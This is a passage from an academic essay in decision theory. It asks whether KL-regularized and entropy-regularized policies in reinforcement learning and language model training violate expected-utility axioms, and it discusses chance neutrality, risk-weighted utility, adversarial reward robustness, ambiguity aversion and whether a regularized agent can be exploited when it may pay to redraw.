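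### A stand-in for unmodeled harm

Designers usually regularize because the proxy reward may miss something harmful. Suppose again that the action worth 10 in Example B does hidden damage of 20. The action does that damage whenever it occurs, whichever policy produced it.

Once the outcome records the damage, the designer has no reason to care what probability the action had. An action worth 10 that causes damage of 20 is equally bad whether the policy takes it half the time or always. Distinguishing outcomes by the action's probability fails all three principles. The designer is worried about what may happen, so the worry belongs in the probabilities of harmful outcomes, not in the value of an outcome once it has happened. Averaging over possible harms never makes a random choice strictly better than the best action.

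A designer could reply that the policy is evidence of harm. A policy that training has pushed hard towards the proxy tends to find actions where the proxy is wrong, so learning that an action came from a policy far from the base policy is bad news. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, discuss a similar case. Learning that a disease one has is very rare may be bad news because it suggests that nobody has developed a treatment. They respond by asking whether the chance still matters once we know every other fact about the world. By then we can learn nothing more about treatments from the rarity of the disease, or about the damage from the policy.

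A designer could also reasonably want some variety in the answers, because if a million people ask the same question and all get the same answer, one mistake reaches everyone. But how often each answer occurs is an ordinary fact about the world. A fixed schedule that gave answer a to 73.1 percent of users would provide the same variety without any randomness.

Dreier's objection to Broome applies here. The designer's actual reason for the ranking J is the harm, although we could also derive J by attributing to the designer a basic dislike of policies far from the base policy.

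### Valuing chances themselves

Only one reading makes the probability itself something to care about. The economist Peter Diamond described a case in which society can give a benefit to only one of two people with equal claims. Tossing a coin seems better than giving it to either of them outright, although exactly one person gets the benefit either way. This preference has the same form as J's when a and b have equal rewards.

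Stefánsson and Bradley give an example in which Bob's father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but the plan outrages him. He is satisfied when his father tosses a coin for it instead. Following Broome, we can distinguish "no watch, after fair treatment" from "no watch, after unfair treatment". This distinction meets Broome's principle because it is rational to prefer the first outcome.

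Stefánsson and Bradley think this reply already implicitly includes a chance in the outcome, since the treatment was fair because Bob had a chance. They propose to do this explicitly, by making probability distributions part of what people can value. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Paul Weirich argued in 1986 that a proper theory of risk should include a lottery's risk in the description of its outcomes.

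Their other example is Ann, a mountaineer who doesn't want to die but values climbs with some risk of death, though not too much. They argue that a desire for excitement or respect doesn't fully explain this, because she wouldn't value a simulated climb nearly as much, even if it were just as exciting.

Ann and Bob both violate what Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, the thesis that once we know whether something happened, its earlier chance of happening should not matter to us. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives a case that supports the thesis. Someone finds a lottery ticket and hopes it belongs to the smaller of two lotteries, where it would have a better chance of winning. Once she knows the ticket has won, it would be irrational to still prefer that it came from the smaller lottery.

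Stefánsson and Bradley prove a theorem that shows what regularized agents must give up. Write V for how desirable something is and P for the agent's degrees of belief. The value of running a policy is the average value of what might happen under it:

V(pi) = sum over x of P(x given pi) V(x and pi)

David Lewis's Principal Principle requires people who know the chance of an event to believe in it to that degree, so P(x given pi) = pi(x). Chance Neutrality makes V(x and pi) equal to V(x). Together they give

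V(pi) = sum over x of pi(x) V(x)

Under Chance Neutrality, the calculation reduces to ordinary expected utility over plain actions, which cannot strictly favor the 73.1 percent policy. A regularized agent that knows its own probabilities must therefore reject Chance Neutrality, and the pair construction expresses that rejection as a utility function.

Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle but argue that rationality does not require this linear formula. Their main evidence is a theorem by Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone's utility depends only on final wealth, and each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. If she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, the linear formula implies that she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. To Stefánsson and Bradley, the first refusal seems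 reasonable and the second absurd. If people can care about chances directly, the first refusal no longer implies the second.

That argument supports J only indirectly. Rabin's cases involve people who avoid risk, whereas the agent in Example A gives up a certain reward of 1 for a gamble with a 26.9 percent chance of nothing. Stefánsson and Bradley call it irrational to prefer a 0.2 chance of $100 to a 0.3 chance if money is all that matters. If reward is all that matters in Example A, the regularized agent makes the same mistake. Ann does not make this mistake because she also cares about the chances, and the regularized agent can be defended in the same way only if it cares about them too.

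Fairness rarely makes the probability of an action a legitimate part of its outcome. It explains why the chances matter in a coin toss between people with equal claims, but an action has no claim to occur, and a base policy learned from examples doesn't usually describe anyone's fair share. The exception would be a program that distributes a scarce benefit, with a base policy that gives each applicant the chance they deserve.

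### Jeffrey's framework

Stefánsson and Bradley use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns desirability to propositions. We can think of a proposition's desirability as how welcome the news that it is true would be. Stefánsson and Bradley pair each possible world with a distribution of chances and leave open which pairs are possible. We can therefore leave out "action b, from a policy that never takes b" without having to invent a value for it.

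Jeffrey's framework also helps with the choice between U1 and U2. We can ask how welcome it would be to learn that the optimal policy ran and a came up. Under U1, this news is exactly as welcome as learning that b came up, while under U2 it is more welcome. The agent's choices between policies still don't reveal which utility function is right, but we can now ask the question without imagining an impossible gamble.

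Mongin and Baccelli criticize Jeffrey's framework in their response to a later book by Bradley. Ethan Bolker's theorem derives desirabilities and degrees of belief from preferences in this framework, but it needs a very rich set of propositions, all with positive probability except the contradiction. This is awkward for regularized policies because the probability that a policy gives to a can take a continuum of values, and a probability measure can give positive probability to only countably many mutually exclusive possibilities. The theorem therefore cannot cover every exact policy, though it can cover ranges such as "between 73 and 74 percent".

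They also object that preferences don't determine beliefs in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose an agent gives good news probability 1/2 and desirability 1, and bad news probability 1/2 and desirability −1. The same preferences fit an agent that gives the good news probability 3/4 and desirability 2/3, and the bad news probability 1/4 and desirability −2.

The Principal Principle removes this freedom for most regularized agents. If the two pieces of news are the two results of a known fair coin, only the first description is allowed. More generally, every alternative description changes the agent's belief in an action given the policy, unless the agent doesn't care which action the policy produces. But the principle adds a requirement on beliefs that does not come from preferences, and decision theorists have traditionally derived beliefs from preferences alone. Mongin and Baccelli object to a similar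 repair by the philosopher James Joyce for this reason.

Their criticism of writing chances into outcomes concerns the Ellsberg paradox. An urn contains one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg's agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Bradley adds to the description of each prize the bet's chance of winning, given the urn's contents, so the choices no longer violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

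Mongin and Baccelli object that the principle now holds only vacuously, and that the added chance describes the whole bet instead of the particular outcome. They prefer to add the chance of drawing a ball of that color from that urn, which does not depend on which bet the agent chose. With that description, the choices violate the principle again.

The same distinction applies to the two probabilities in the regularized objective. An action's probability under the base policy, pi0(x), is the same whichever policy the agent chooses, but its probability under the chosen policy, pi(x), depends on that choice. Their standard would allow pi0(x) as part of an outcome but not pi(x). It would therefore exclude the entropy term, which causes the conflict with independence.

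### Does redescription hide a separate attitude to risk?

Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds an attitude to risk to the usual utilities and probabilities. A gamble's value is its lowest utility plus each increase in utility from one prize to the next better one, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least the better prize. For an agent who squares these probabilities, an even chance of utility 100 or 0 is worth 25 instead of 50. Buchak calls this agent Rhoda and argues that expected-utility theory cannot capture such preferences because it leaves out a component of instrumental rationality.

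Richard Pettigrew accepts Rhoda's preferences but not the new theory. He set out his alternative in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) and a 2015 article. He holds that the value of an act should be an estimate of the utility it will bring, and that estimates should be expectations. He therefore assigns utility to pairs of an outcome and an act, multiplying the outcome's ordinary utility by a factor that reflects the agent's attitude to risk.

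The table applies this to one of Buchak's examples. Rhoda values the gamble at 4.14, and so does the expectation of Pettigrew's utilities.

| Prize | Probability | Ordinary utility | Factor | Pettigrew's utility | Pettigrew's utility after subtracting 5 from every ordinary utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 1.7 | 5.1 | −3.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

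In her reply, *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak grants that this construction is consistent and avoids the problem of allowing almost any utilities. But it assigns the gamble's best prize a lower utility than its worst. Pettigrew explains that Rhoda was lucky to get the best prize, while the worst prize at least came with a chance of something better. Buchak's stronger point, shown in the last column, is that subtracting a constant from every ordinary utility should change nothing, yet the best prize now ranks first. She concludes that Pettigrew's utility fails to separate how much Rhoda values a prize from how she weighs risk.

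That objection doesn't apply to U1 and U2, because they subtract a penalty instead of multiplying by a factor. Adding 5 to every reward adds 5 to the utility of every pair and leaves their order unchanged. But we still need a way to choose between U1 and U2. Pettigrew's approach would do this by restricting the form of the utility function. For instance, requiring it to preserve the differences in reward between a policy's actions would leave only U2.

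Buchak's theory does not support randomizing in Example A either. An agent like Rhoda assigns a value of p squared to a policy that takes a with probability p, so she values the optimal policy at 0.534 and "always a" at 1. An agent with any other increasing risk function also ranks "always a" first.

Buchak also objects that outcome-act pairs mix means and ends, whereas decision theory should describe both and attach utility only to ends. Pettigrew replies with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a person may reasonably think a prisoner's death is worse if she does the killing than if a firing squad does. He sees no reason why acts could matter in moral cases but not in others. He still gives ends a role by starting from a reference pair, such as "£50, from an act that guarantees £50", and adjusting its utility for risk.

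A regularized agent has a different reference pair. U1 and U2 both equal the plain reward r(x) when the base policy produces the action. In Example A, a is worth 1 when the base policy produces it but only 0.307 when it is certain. The reward therefore measures how good an action is when the base policy produces it, and Pettigrew's analogy with a guaranteed £50 fails.

Buchak prefers to keep utility, belief and attitude to risk separate because each has a recognizable role in preferences. Designers similarly choose the reward, the base policy and beta in J separately, and can change beta without changing their view of which responses are good. Combining all three into one utility gives the same ranking of policies but hides this division.

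Schwarz thinks the wider dispute is largely verbal. Economists often use "utility" for the value of material goods, while philosophers use it for everything an agent ultimately cares about. He would put no substantial limits on redescription, and he accepts that any behavior can then fit expected-utility theory. If he wanted a theory that made predictions, he would keep the expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function, and he cites Pettigrew's work as an example. His textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, treats an outcome as something that specifies everything the agent cares about.

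Even on Schwarz's permissive view, the pair construction does not describe the usual designer. An outcome that specified everything such a designer cares about would include the harm but could leave out the policy. The view does allow for an agent whose only goal is to follow the ranking J, and the pairs would describe that agent correctly. But a designer who wants to prevent harm would still need a separate reason to build such an agent.

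## Can regularized choice be justified without changing the outcomes?

A designer who wants to prevent harm could try to justify regularized choice without redescribing the outcomes. Four proposals take this approach. The first restricts the agent's options, the second makes the reward uncertain, the third treats the policy as the answer to an inference problem, and the fourth drops the independence axiom and allows the agent to prefer randomizing.

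### A limit on options

The quantilizer in Example B violates no axiom if its only options are policies that respect its cap of 1/2. A mixture of two such policies also respects the cap, so the VNM axioms apply to this set of policies without becoming vacuous. Six of the permitted policies choose between two of the four actions with a fair coin, and all the others are mixtures of those six. The coin between 0 and 1 earns 0.5 on average, and the coin between 2 and 10 earns 6, the most of any permitted policy. An expected-reward maximizer limited to these policies would choose that coin, as the quantilizer does.

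A hard limit on KL divergence works the same way. In Example A, a limit of 0.111 nats permits any probability of a between 26.9 and 73.1 percent, and the agent picks 73.1. The KL penalty leads to the same policy, but the two agents react differently when the rewards change. If the reward of a drops from 1 to 0.01, the agent with the penalty lowers the probability of a to about 50.25 percent, and if the reward rises to 2, it raises the probability to 88.1 percent. The agent with the limit stays at 73.1 percent in both cases. A fixed limit therefore can't explain the behavior of an agent with a fixed penalty weight.

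Some limits on options are plainly real. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, study an agent that doesn't know which task it has to solve and keeps trying until it succeeds. In one of their examples, a cookie is hidden in one of two jars. Suppose it is in the left jar with probability 0.9, and the searcher uses the same policy on every attempt, with no memory of earlier failures. If the policy picks a jar with probability y, finding a cookie in that jar takes 1/y attempts on average. They prove that the best policy picks each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, which here means looking left 75 percent of the time. The search then takes 1.6 attempts on average, whereas a searcher that always looks left never finishes if the cookie is in the other jar.

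Only the number of attempts matters here, and the searcher minimizes its expected value, so this is ordinary expected-utility maximization. Randomizing is strictly better only because the searcher has no memory. With memory, it would look left first and then right, and need 1.1 attempts on average. The optimal policy in Example A solves a search of this kind if a is the target with probability 0.881. This justification might suit a language model that someone samples repeatedly until an answer passes a check, but it doesn't apply when the model answers only once.

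The quantilizer's cap is harder to defend as a real limit, because nothing in the environment enforces it. If the cap were an obstacle to an agent that cared only about expected reward, the agent would give up as much as 4 units of reward to remove it, since removal would raise its expected reward from 6 to 10. Few designers who install a cap want the program to treat it as an obstacle. The cap is better understood as the designer's decision. The designer could have installed "always 10" and needs a reason for not doing so.

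### An adversary who alters the reward

Averaging over possible reward functions never makes a random policy strictly best, but preparing for the worst case can. The KL penalty turns out to be a worst case in disguise:

−beta KL(pi, pi0) = min over g of { −E_pi[g] + beta ln E_pi0[exp(g/beta)] }

Here g assigns a number to each action, E_pi is an average under the policy, and E_pi0 is an average under the base policy. To prove the identity, take any g and define a policy pi_g by multiplying each pi0(x) by exp(g(x)/beta) and rescaling. Writing out KL(pi, pi_g) shows that the expression in braces equals

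−beta KL(pi, pi0) + beta KL(pi, pi_g)

The second term is never negative, and it is zero when pi_g = pi. That happens when g(x) = beta ln( pi(x) / pi0(x) ), so this g gives the minimum.

Adding the expected reward to both sides gives

J(pi) = min over g of { E_pi[r − g] + beta ln E_pi0[exp(g/beta)] }

An imaginary adversary subtracts g(x) from the reward of each action and gives the agent the second term as compensation. Adding a constant to g raises the compensation by the same constant, so we can consider only changes with no compensation, without loss of generality. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) states the resulting rule that the adversary may use any g for which E_pi0[exp(g/beta)] is at most 1. (The paper's beta is the reciprocal of the one used here.) J(pi) is then the lowest expected reward the adversary can force on the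 policy.

In Example A, the rule limits exp(g(a)) + exp(g(b)) to at most 2, so the adversary can cut the reward of a only by raising the reward of b.

| Policy | Worst-case reward of a | Worst-case reward of b | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal policy | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| a at 90 percent | 0.412 | 1.609 | 0.532 |
| Always a | 0.307 | Unlimited | 0.307 |

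If the policy always chooses a, the adversary can cut the reward for a by almost 0.693, because it can raise the reward for b as far as it likes and the policy never collects that reward. No permitted change lowers the expected reward of the base policy.

These worst-case rewards are the values of U1 from the pair construction. Here each value is an ordinary amount of reward, and it depends on the policy only because the adversary responds to the policy.

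*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* proves a general version for any concave objective, including expert imitation and entropy bonuses. It also proves that the regularized optimum is an optimal policy for the worst-case reward, and presents this as a guarantee that the policy is optimal for some reward "in the axiomatic utility theory sense". The guarantee is weak in Example A because the worst-case reward is 0.620 for both actions, so every policy is optimal for it, including "always a". The 73.1 percent policy is strictly preferred because the adversary can respond to whatever policy the agent picks.

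The adversary also has to choose its changes knowing the policy's probabilities but not which action the policy will draw. If it could wait for the draw, it would cut the reward of whichever action came up by almost 0.693, and the agent would do best by always taking a. If it had to move first and the agent could see the altered rewards, the agent could take the better action.

A reward model with fixed errors does not respond to the designer's choice of policy, so it is not such an adversary. The designer might still find the worst case useful as a precaution, but then it matters what the precaution covers.

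### What the regularized policy is protected against

Brekelmans and colleagues show that a policy earns at least J(pi) under every permitted change to the reward. For example, if the reward of a falls by 0.6, a permitted change must raise the reward of b by at least 1.727. The optimal policy then earns at least 0.757, while "always a" earns 0.4.

Now suppose a falls by 0.6 and b doesn't change. The rule forbids this, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the optimal policy earns only 0.292, less than the 0.4 that "always a" earns. The KL penalty doesn't protect against the designer's most basic worry, that the action with the best score is worse than it looks and no other action is better than it looks to make up for it.

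The permitted cuts can also be very small, because an action's reward can fall by at most beta ln(1/pi0(x)). In Example B with beta = 1, this limit is 1.386 for each action, far less than the hidden damage of 20. A cut of 20 would require a beta above 14.4, and the other rewards would also have to rise enormously. With beta at about 14.4, the optimal policy would still take the harmful action 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the base policy. With beta at 0.001, as in the mathematics training of Brantley and colleagues, the reward for a response with a base probability of e^(−100) could fall by at most 0.1.

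Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the adversary's behavior over several steps in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. Strong regularization protects the agent from large cuts but lowers its regularized value. With weak regularization, the policy is nearly deterministic and the adversary can do little.

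The guarantee also depends on how the designer writes the objective. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar result for an entropy bonus, with no base policy. For two actions and beta = 1, Brekelmans and colleagues write the corresponding rule as exp(g(a)) + exp(g(b)) being at most 1. This rule doesn't allow the adversary to leave the rewards unchanged, only to raise them. In Example A, the adversary's worst case makes both actions worth 1.313. Brekelmans and colleagues reasonably find a guarantee against higher rewards unsatisfying and recommend the KL version. But an entropy bonus produces the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform base policy, so we can't tell from the agent's behavior which guarantee its designer had in mind.

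Eysenbach and Levine also give a more practical reason for spreading probability across actions. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got around it. This is good evidence that variety can help in a changed environment, though their proof of robustness to such changes requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward.

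The quantilizer fits the designer's worry better. Suppose each action has a hidden, nonnegative cost, and the designer knows only that the average cost under the base policy is at most k. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the action whose probability the chosen policy raises by the largest factor, so the expected cost is k times that factor. The designer should then maximize expected reward minus this amount.

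In Example B, a policy that can at most double base probabilities earns up to 6. Raising the limit from 2 to 4 adds 2 units of reward per unit of the factor, and lowering it slightly from 2 loses 2.5 per unit. The 1/2-quantilizer is therefore the best policy when k is between 2 and 2.5. Below that range, "always 10" is best, and above 3.25 the base policy is. If the action worth 10 does damage of 20, then k is 5, and a designer who knew this would keep the base policy. This agrees with the earlier totals of −1.75 for the base policy and −4 for the quantilizer.

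This argument gives up independence, since the worst case depends on the whole policy, but the outcomes are just reward and damage. It doesn't require some other action to get better whenever one gets worse. It does require an estimate of k, and it leads to a quantilizer with q = 1/2 only when that estimate falls in a narrow range.

### Ambiguity aversion

Economists have a theory of this kind of caution. They call a choice ambiguous when the decision-maker doesn't know the probabilities, and an act is an option that gives a particular result, possibly a lottery, in each state of the world. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterize agents who value an act f at

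V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

where p ranges over probability distributions on the states. The function u reflects the agent's attitude to risk, and the cost c(p) reflects its attitude to ambiguity. A high cost makes a distribution less of a threat.

J has this form if the states are the adversary's possible changes to the reward and the outcomes are amounts of reward. The adversary's fee is a suitable cost if we consider only changes that average zero under the base policy, because it is then never negative and is zero when the reward doesn't change. In Example A, the worst such change moves 0.5 from a to b, which makes both actions worth 0.5, and adding the fee of 0.120 brings the value to 0.620.

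In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) lists the axioms behind these preferences. Completeness, transitivity and continuity stay, but independence becomes weaker. If an agent prefers one act to another when both are mixed with a lottery that is the same in every state, the preference must still hold when another such lottery replaces the first in the same proportions. Under a new axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent who is indifferent between two acts must find a mixture of them at least as good as either.

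An uncertainty-averse agent can strictly prefer a fair coin when both actions in Example A have reward 0, because the coin is a hedge when the agent doesn't know which reward will fall.

Unlike the pair construction, this account restricts how an agent can rank policies. For example, an agent might want its probability of taking a to be as far from 0.4 as possible. It would be indifferent between probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, but an equal mixture of those policies takes a with probability 0.4, which it likes least. Uncertainty aversion forbids this ranking. The account still allows an agent to want that probability as close to 0.4 as possible, so it is far from a full explanation of J.

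The best-known preferences in this family, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences, look even more like J because their cost is a KL divergence, c(p) = theta KL(p, q). Here q is the agent's best guess at the probabilities, and theta measures how much the agent trusts it. But the divergence applies to the probabilities of the states, which the agent doesn't control. A multiplier agent with theta = 1 values a fair coin that pays 1 or 0 at 0.380, less than the average of 0.5, because it fears that the odds are worse than they seem. The KL penalty in J doesn't make the regularized agent pessimistic about chance. In Example A, the optimal regularized policy is worth 0.620, more than the base policy's 0.5, because the agent itself makes the better action more likely.

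Multiplier preferences help with the Ellsberg paradox. Strzalecki shows that they are exactly the preferences in Maccheroni and colleagues' family that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle across states. They can also be represented by a formula that takes the expected utility u in each state, applies −exp(−u/theta), and averages the results.

The urn has one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Baccelli and Mongin number the balls, so that the state of the world records both the colors of the balls in the urn and the number of the ball drawn. Ball 1 is red, and balls 2 and 3 can each be black or yellow, which gives four possible urns. Suppose the four urns are equally likely, each ball has the same chance of being drawn, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and theta is 1.

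| Bet | Chance of winning in the four urns | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Black | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.306 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.667 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.639 |

Each value is the known chance of winning that would be equally good. The agent prefers betting on red to betting on black, and on "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg's agent does, and the prizes are still just money. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most successful of the redescriptions they examine, because it restates the uncertainty and leaves the outcomes unchanged. The sure-thing principle fails for the two kinds of uncertainty combined, but it holds non-vacuously for each kind separately.

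The adversarial account of J takes the same approach. It adds the unknown reward to the states of the world and uses a weaker independence axiom, so it is a better candidate for a justification than writing the policy into the outcome. Its weak point is the cost function, because a designer would have to believe that the plausibility of errors in the reward declines exactly as this function specifies, including that a drop in one action's reward comes with a rise in another's.

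### Inference

Another way to justify J is to treat it as a measure of how closely a policy approximates a target distribution, pi*, since J(pi) = C − beta KL(pi, pi*). Korbak and colleagues read the formula for pi* as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r/beta) as the strength of the evidence for each response. The ranking of policies still violates independence over plain actions, but on this view it measures accuracy rather than expressing a preference between gambles.

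This explains the number but not why the program should sample its answers. In Example A, if exactly one of the two answers is correct, each is equally likely at first, and the evidence is e times as probable if a is correct, then the probability that a is correct is 0.731. A program that always answers a is right 73.1 percent of the time, while one that samples from the target distribution is right only 60.7 percent. Inference can justify the program's beliefs, but the designer needs a further reason to sample answers from them, such as wanting a range of plausible answers.

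Eysenbach and Levine raised a different objection in 2019. Some researchers introduce an imaginary event called "optimality", whose probability is proportional to the exponential of the reward, and choose the policy that makes it most likely. In Example A, that policy always takes a. When the environment is random, this approach also encourages gambling. It prefers an even chance of 0 or 2 to a certain 1, because the exponential gives large rewards extra weight. Researchers avoid this by maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood instead, which Eysenbach and Levine take as a sign that likelihood isn't what those researchers want to maximize.

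This objection doesn't apply when the base policy is a fixed prior and there is a single choice. The log-likelihood is then C/beta, which doesn't depend on the policy, and J/beta is lower by exactly the divergence from the target. Raising the bound J/beta therefore just means approximating the target better.

The inference reading also leaves open which divergence to use. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, restate the connection and note that KL-regularized training minimizes KL(pi, pi*), which only lightly penalizes a policy for covering just part of the target pi*. They minimize KL(pi*, pi) instead. Both divergences have the same minimum if the policy can match the target exactly, but they penalize other policies very differently.

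They made this choice because they needed to find as many kinds of bad output as possible. Their target distribution gave extra weight to bad outputs. One model learned to produce these outputs so that a second model could be trained to make them less often. In a small test with two-token outputs, standard training made bad outputs rarer at first and then nearly stopped improving, while their method kept improving at almost the same average reward. So inference gives designers a useful way to work with target distributions, but which objective they should use, J or another, depends on what the distribution is for.

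### A taste for randomizing

Finally, one can deny that rationality requires independence and accept the preference for randomizing as a real preference. The economist Mark Machina proposed in 1985 that people's choices may look random because they have stable preferences over lotteries and sometimes like a mixture best. Such preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity but violate independence. For a single choice, J represents exactly this kind of preference.

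The fit fails when the environment also supplies some of the randomness. An agent that cares only about the lottery over a and b should be indifferent between randomizing for itself and following a coin flip it has observed, but J is higher when the agent randomizes for itself.

Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki studied a more specific model in 2015. Their agent maximizes

sum over x of [ p(x) u(x) − c(p(x)) ]

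where c is a convex cost of giving an action probability p(x). Setting u(x) = r(x) + beta ln pi0(x) and c(y) = beta y ln y gives J, and with it Luce's condition on the odds between actions. Other costs give other behavior. With c(y) = y²/2, for example, the agent in Example A always takes a. Brekelmans and colleagues likewise find that some relatives of the KL divergence lead to an optimal policy that takes one action for certain. Regularizing therefore doesn't always mean randomizing. The KL penalty does so because the first sliver of probability on a neglected action reduces the penalty so steeply.

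In a 2019 theory by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, an agent has a reason to mix because it is unsure which utility function to use. It judges each lottery by whichever function makes the lottery look worst, so mixing protects it against relying on the wrong one. This is close to the adversarial account of J, except that the agent's doubts about its own tastes replace the adversary.

There is evidence that people sometimes randomize on purpose. In an experiment published in 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same lotteries several times in a row and told them beforehand that the questions would repeat. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question. Forgetting or failing to notice the repetition can hardly explain this. It looks more like deliberate hedging, though the experiment doesn't show whether people would defend their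 answers on reflection.

Older evidence is more ambiguous. In experiments on probability matching, people and animals choose each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded, instead of always choosing the best one. If the left option is rewarded on 75 percent of trials and the right option on the rest, matching earns a reward 62.5 percent of the time, while always choosing left earns one 75 percent of the time. Eysenbach and Levine cite examples in ants, bees, fish, ducks and pigeons, and a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched while rats almost always picked the better option. They say the cause is still an open problem. They also call matching equivalent to maximizing reward plus entropy, but this is true only if the reward is the logarithm of the quantity being matched. With rewards of 1 and 0, choosing in direct proportion to reward would mean always taking the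 option with reward 1, whereas maximizing reward plus entropy would mean sometimes taking the other.

Even if people like to randomize, a designer has no obvious reason to give a program the same preference. Eysenbach and Levine point out that many papers on entropy-regularized training evaluate a deterministic version of the trained policy, which suggests that those researchers valued randomness only during training.

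## Can a regularized agent be exploited when it chooses in steps?

A preference for randomizing looks most costly after the draw. Suppose the agent in Example A draws a from its optimal policy and, before it acts, someone offers to let it draw again for a fee. If the agent evaluates its options afresh, keeping a means getting a for certain, which has a J of 0.307, while a new draw has a J of 0.620. It would therefore pay up to 0.313 to redraw. After drawing b, it would pay up to 1.313, because b for certain has a J of −0.693. In general, it would pay up to beta ln(1/pi*(x)) after drawing x. This averages to beta times the policy's entropy, or 0.582 per draw in this example.

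At a fee of 0.3, the agent pays to redraw after every draw, whichever action comes up. Three redraws cost it 0.9, more than the 0.620 that the whole choice was worth. It is then in the same position as before the first redraw.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe the general problem. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries but prefers a coin toss between them seems to want another toss as soon as the coin has landed. The problem is worse if she prefers one lottery to the other, because she would never carry out the less preferred one. This is the case in Example A, where the agent prefers a for certain to b for certain.

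### Risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) denies that the agent should evaluate its options afresh. In his example, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a fair coin to giving it to either child outright. When Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright and asks her to toss again, but she replies that he has had his chance.

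Machina considers the mother consistent. Her preference for a toss concerned the whole procedure, which included Benjamin's chance of winning even though he lost. Dekel and colleagues summarize the proposal as saying that a person's later preferences are her original ones conditioned on the risk she has already borne, so she always carries out her plan.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that a second toss would destroy the fairness that was the reason for the first. If the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, Benjamin's overall chance rises to three quarters and Abigail's falls to one quarter.

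The same arithmetic applies to the regularized agent. If it redraws once whenever it draws a, it takes a only 53.4 percent of the time, and J falls from 0.620 to 0.532. If it redraws only after b, it takes a 92.8 percent of the time, and J falls to 0.494. If it redraws whichever option it draws first, the probabilities stay at 73.1 and 26.9 percent and J stays at 0.620, minus any fee. An agent that scores the whole procedure therefore has no reason to pay for a redraw.

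### Does the pair make the agent keep its draw?

The pair construction seems suited to this purpose, because it makes the risk already borne part of the outcome. The mother's outcome becomes "Abigail, after a fair toss", and the agent's becomes (a, pi*). Whether the agent keeps its draw still depends on which utility we assign to the pairs.

Each pair gives the probabilities that the whole procedure ends in a and in b. The table compares keeping a draw with redrawing once for free, assuming the agent would have kept the other action if it had drawn that instead. In the first row, the value of each outcome is J evaluated at the policy that produced it.

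| Utility | Drew a: keep | Drew a: redraw | Drew b: keep | Drew b: redraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J of the policy | 0.620 | 0.532 | 0.620 | 0.494 |
| U2 | 0.889 | 0.729 | −0.111 | 0.298 |
| U1 | 0.620 | 0.702 | 0.620 | 0.799 |

All three utilities average to J for every policy, but only the first makes the agent keep its draw every time. With U2 the agent keeps a but would rather redraw b, because another chance at the reward outweighs the larger penalty. With U1 it would redraw either action. After drawing a, for instance, redrawing makes a rarer overall and so reduces the penalty on it. This makes the agent worse off in the case where it drew b, but it already knows that it didn't.

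This is surprising, because expected-utility maximizers normally carry out their plans. But this assumes that a choice in one branch of a decision doesn't change the outcomes in the other branches. When outcomes contain the policy, redrawing after b also changes what a would have been worth. An agent with U2 that expects an offer to redraw for 0.1 can foresee that it will keep a and redraw b. At the start, that prospect is worth 0.467 to the agent, so even though it satisfies the axioms over pairs, it would pay up to 0.153 to block an offer it could have declined.

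The mother avoids this problem under U2 because she is indifferent between the children. With equal rewards, U2 equals J of the policy, so she has no reason to toss again. Machina's example therefore supports the regularized agent less than it seems to, because that agent cares which action it draws.

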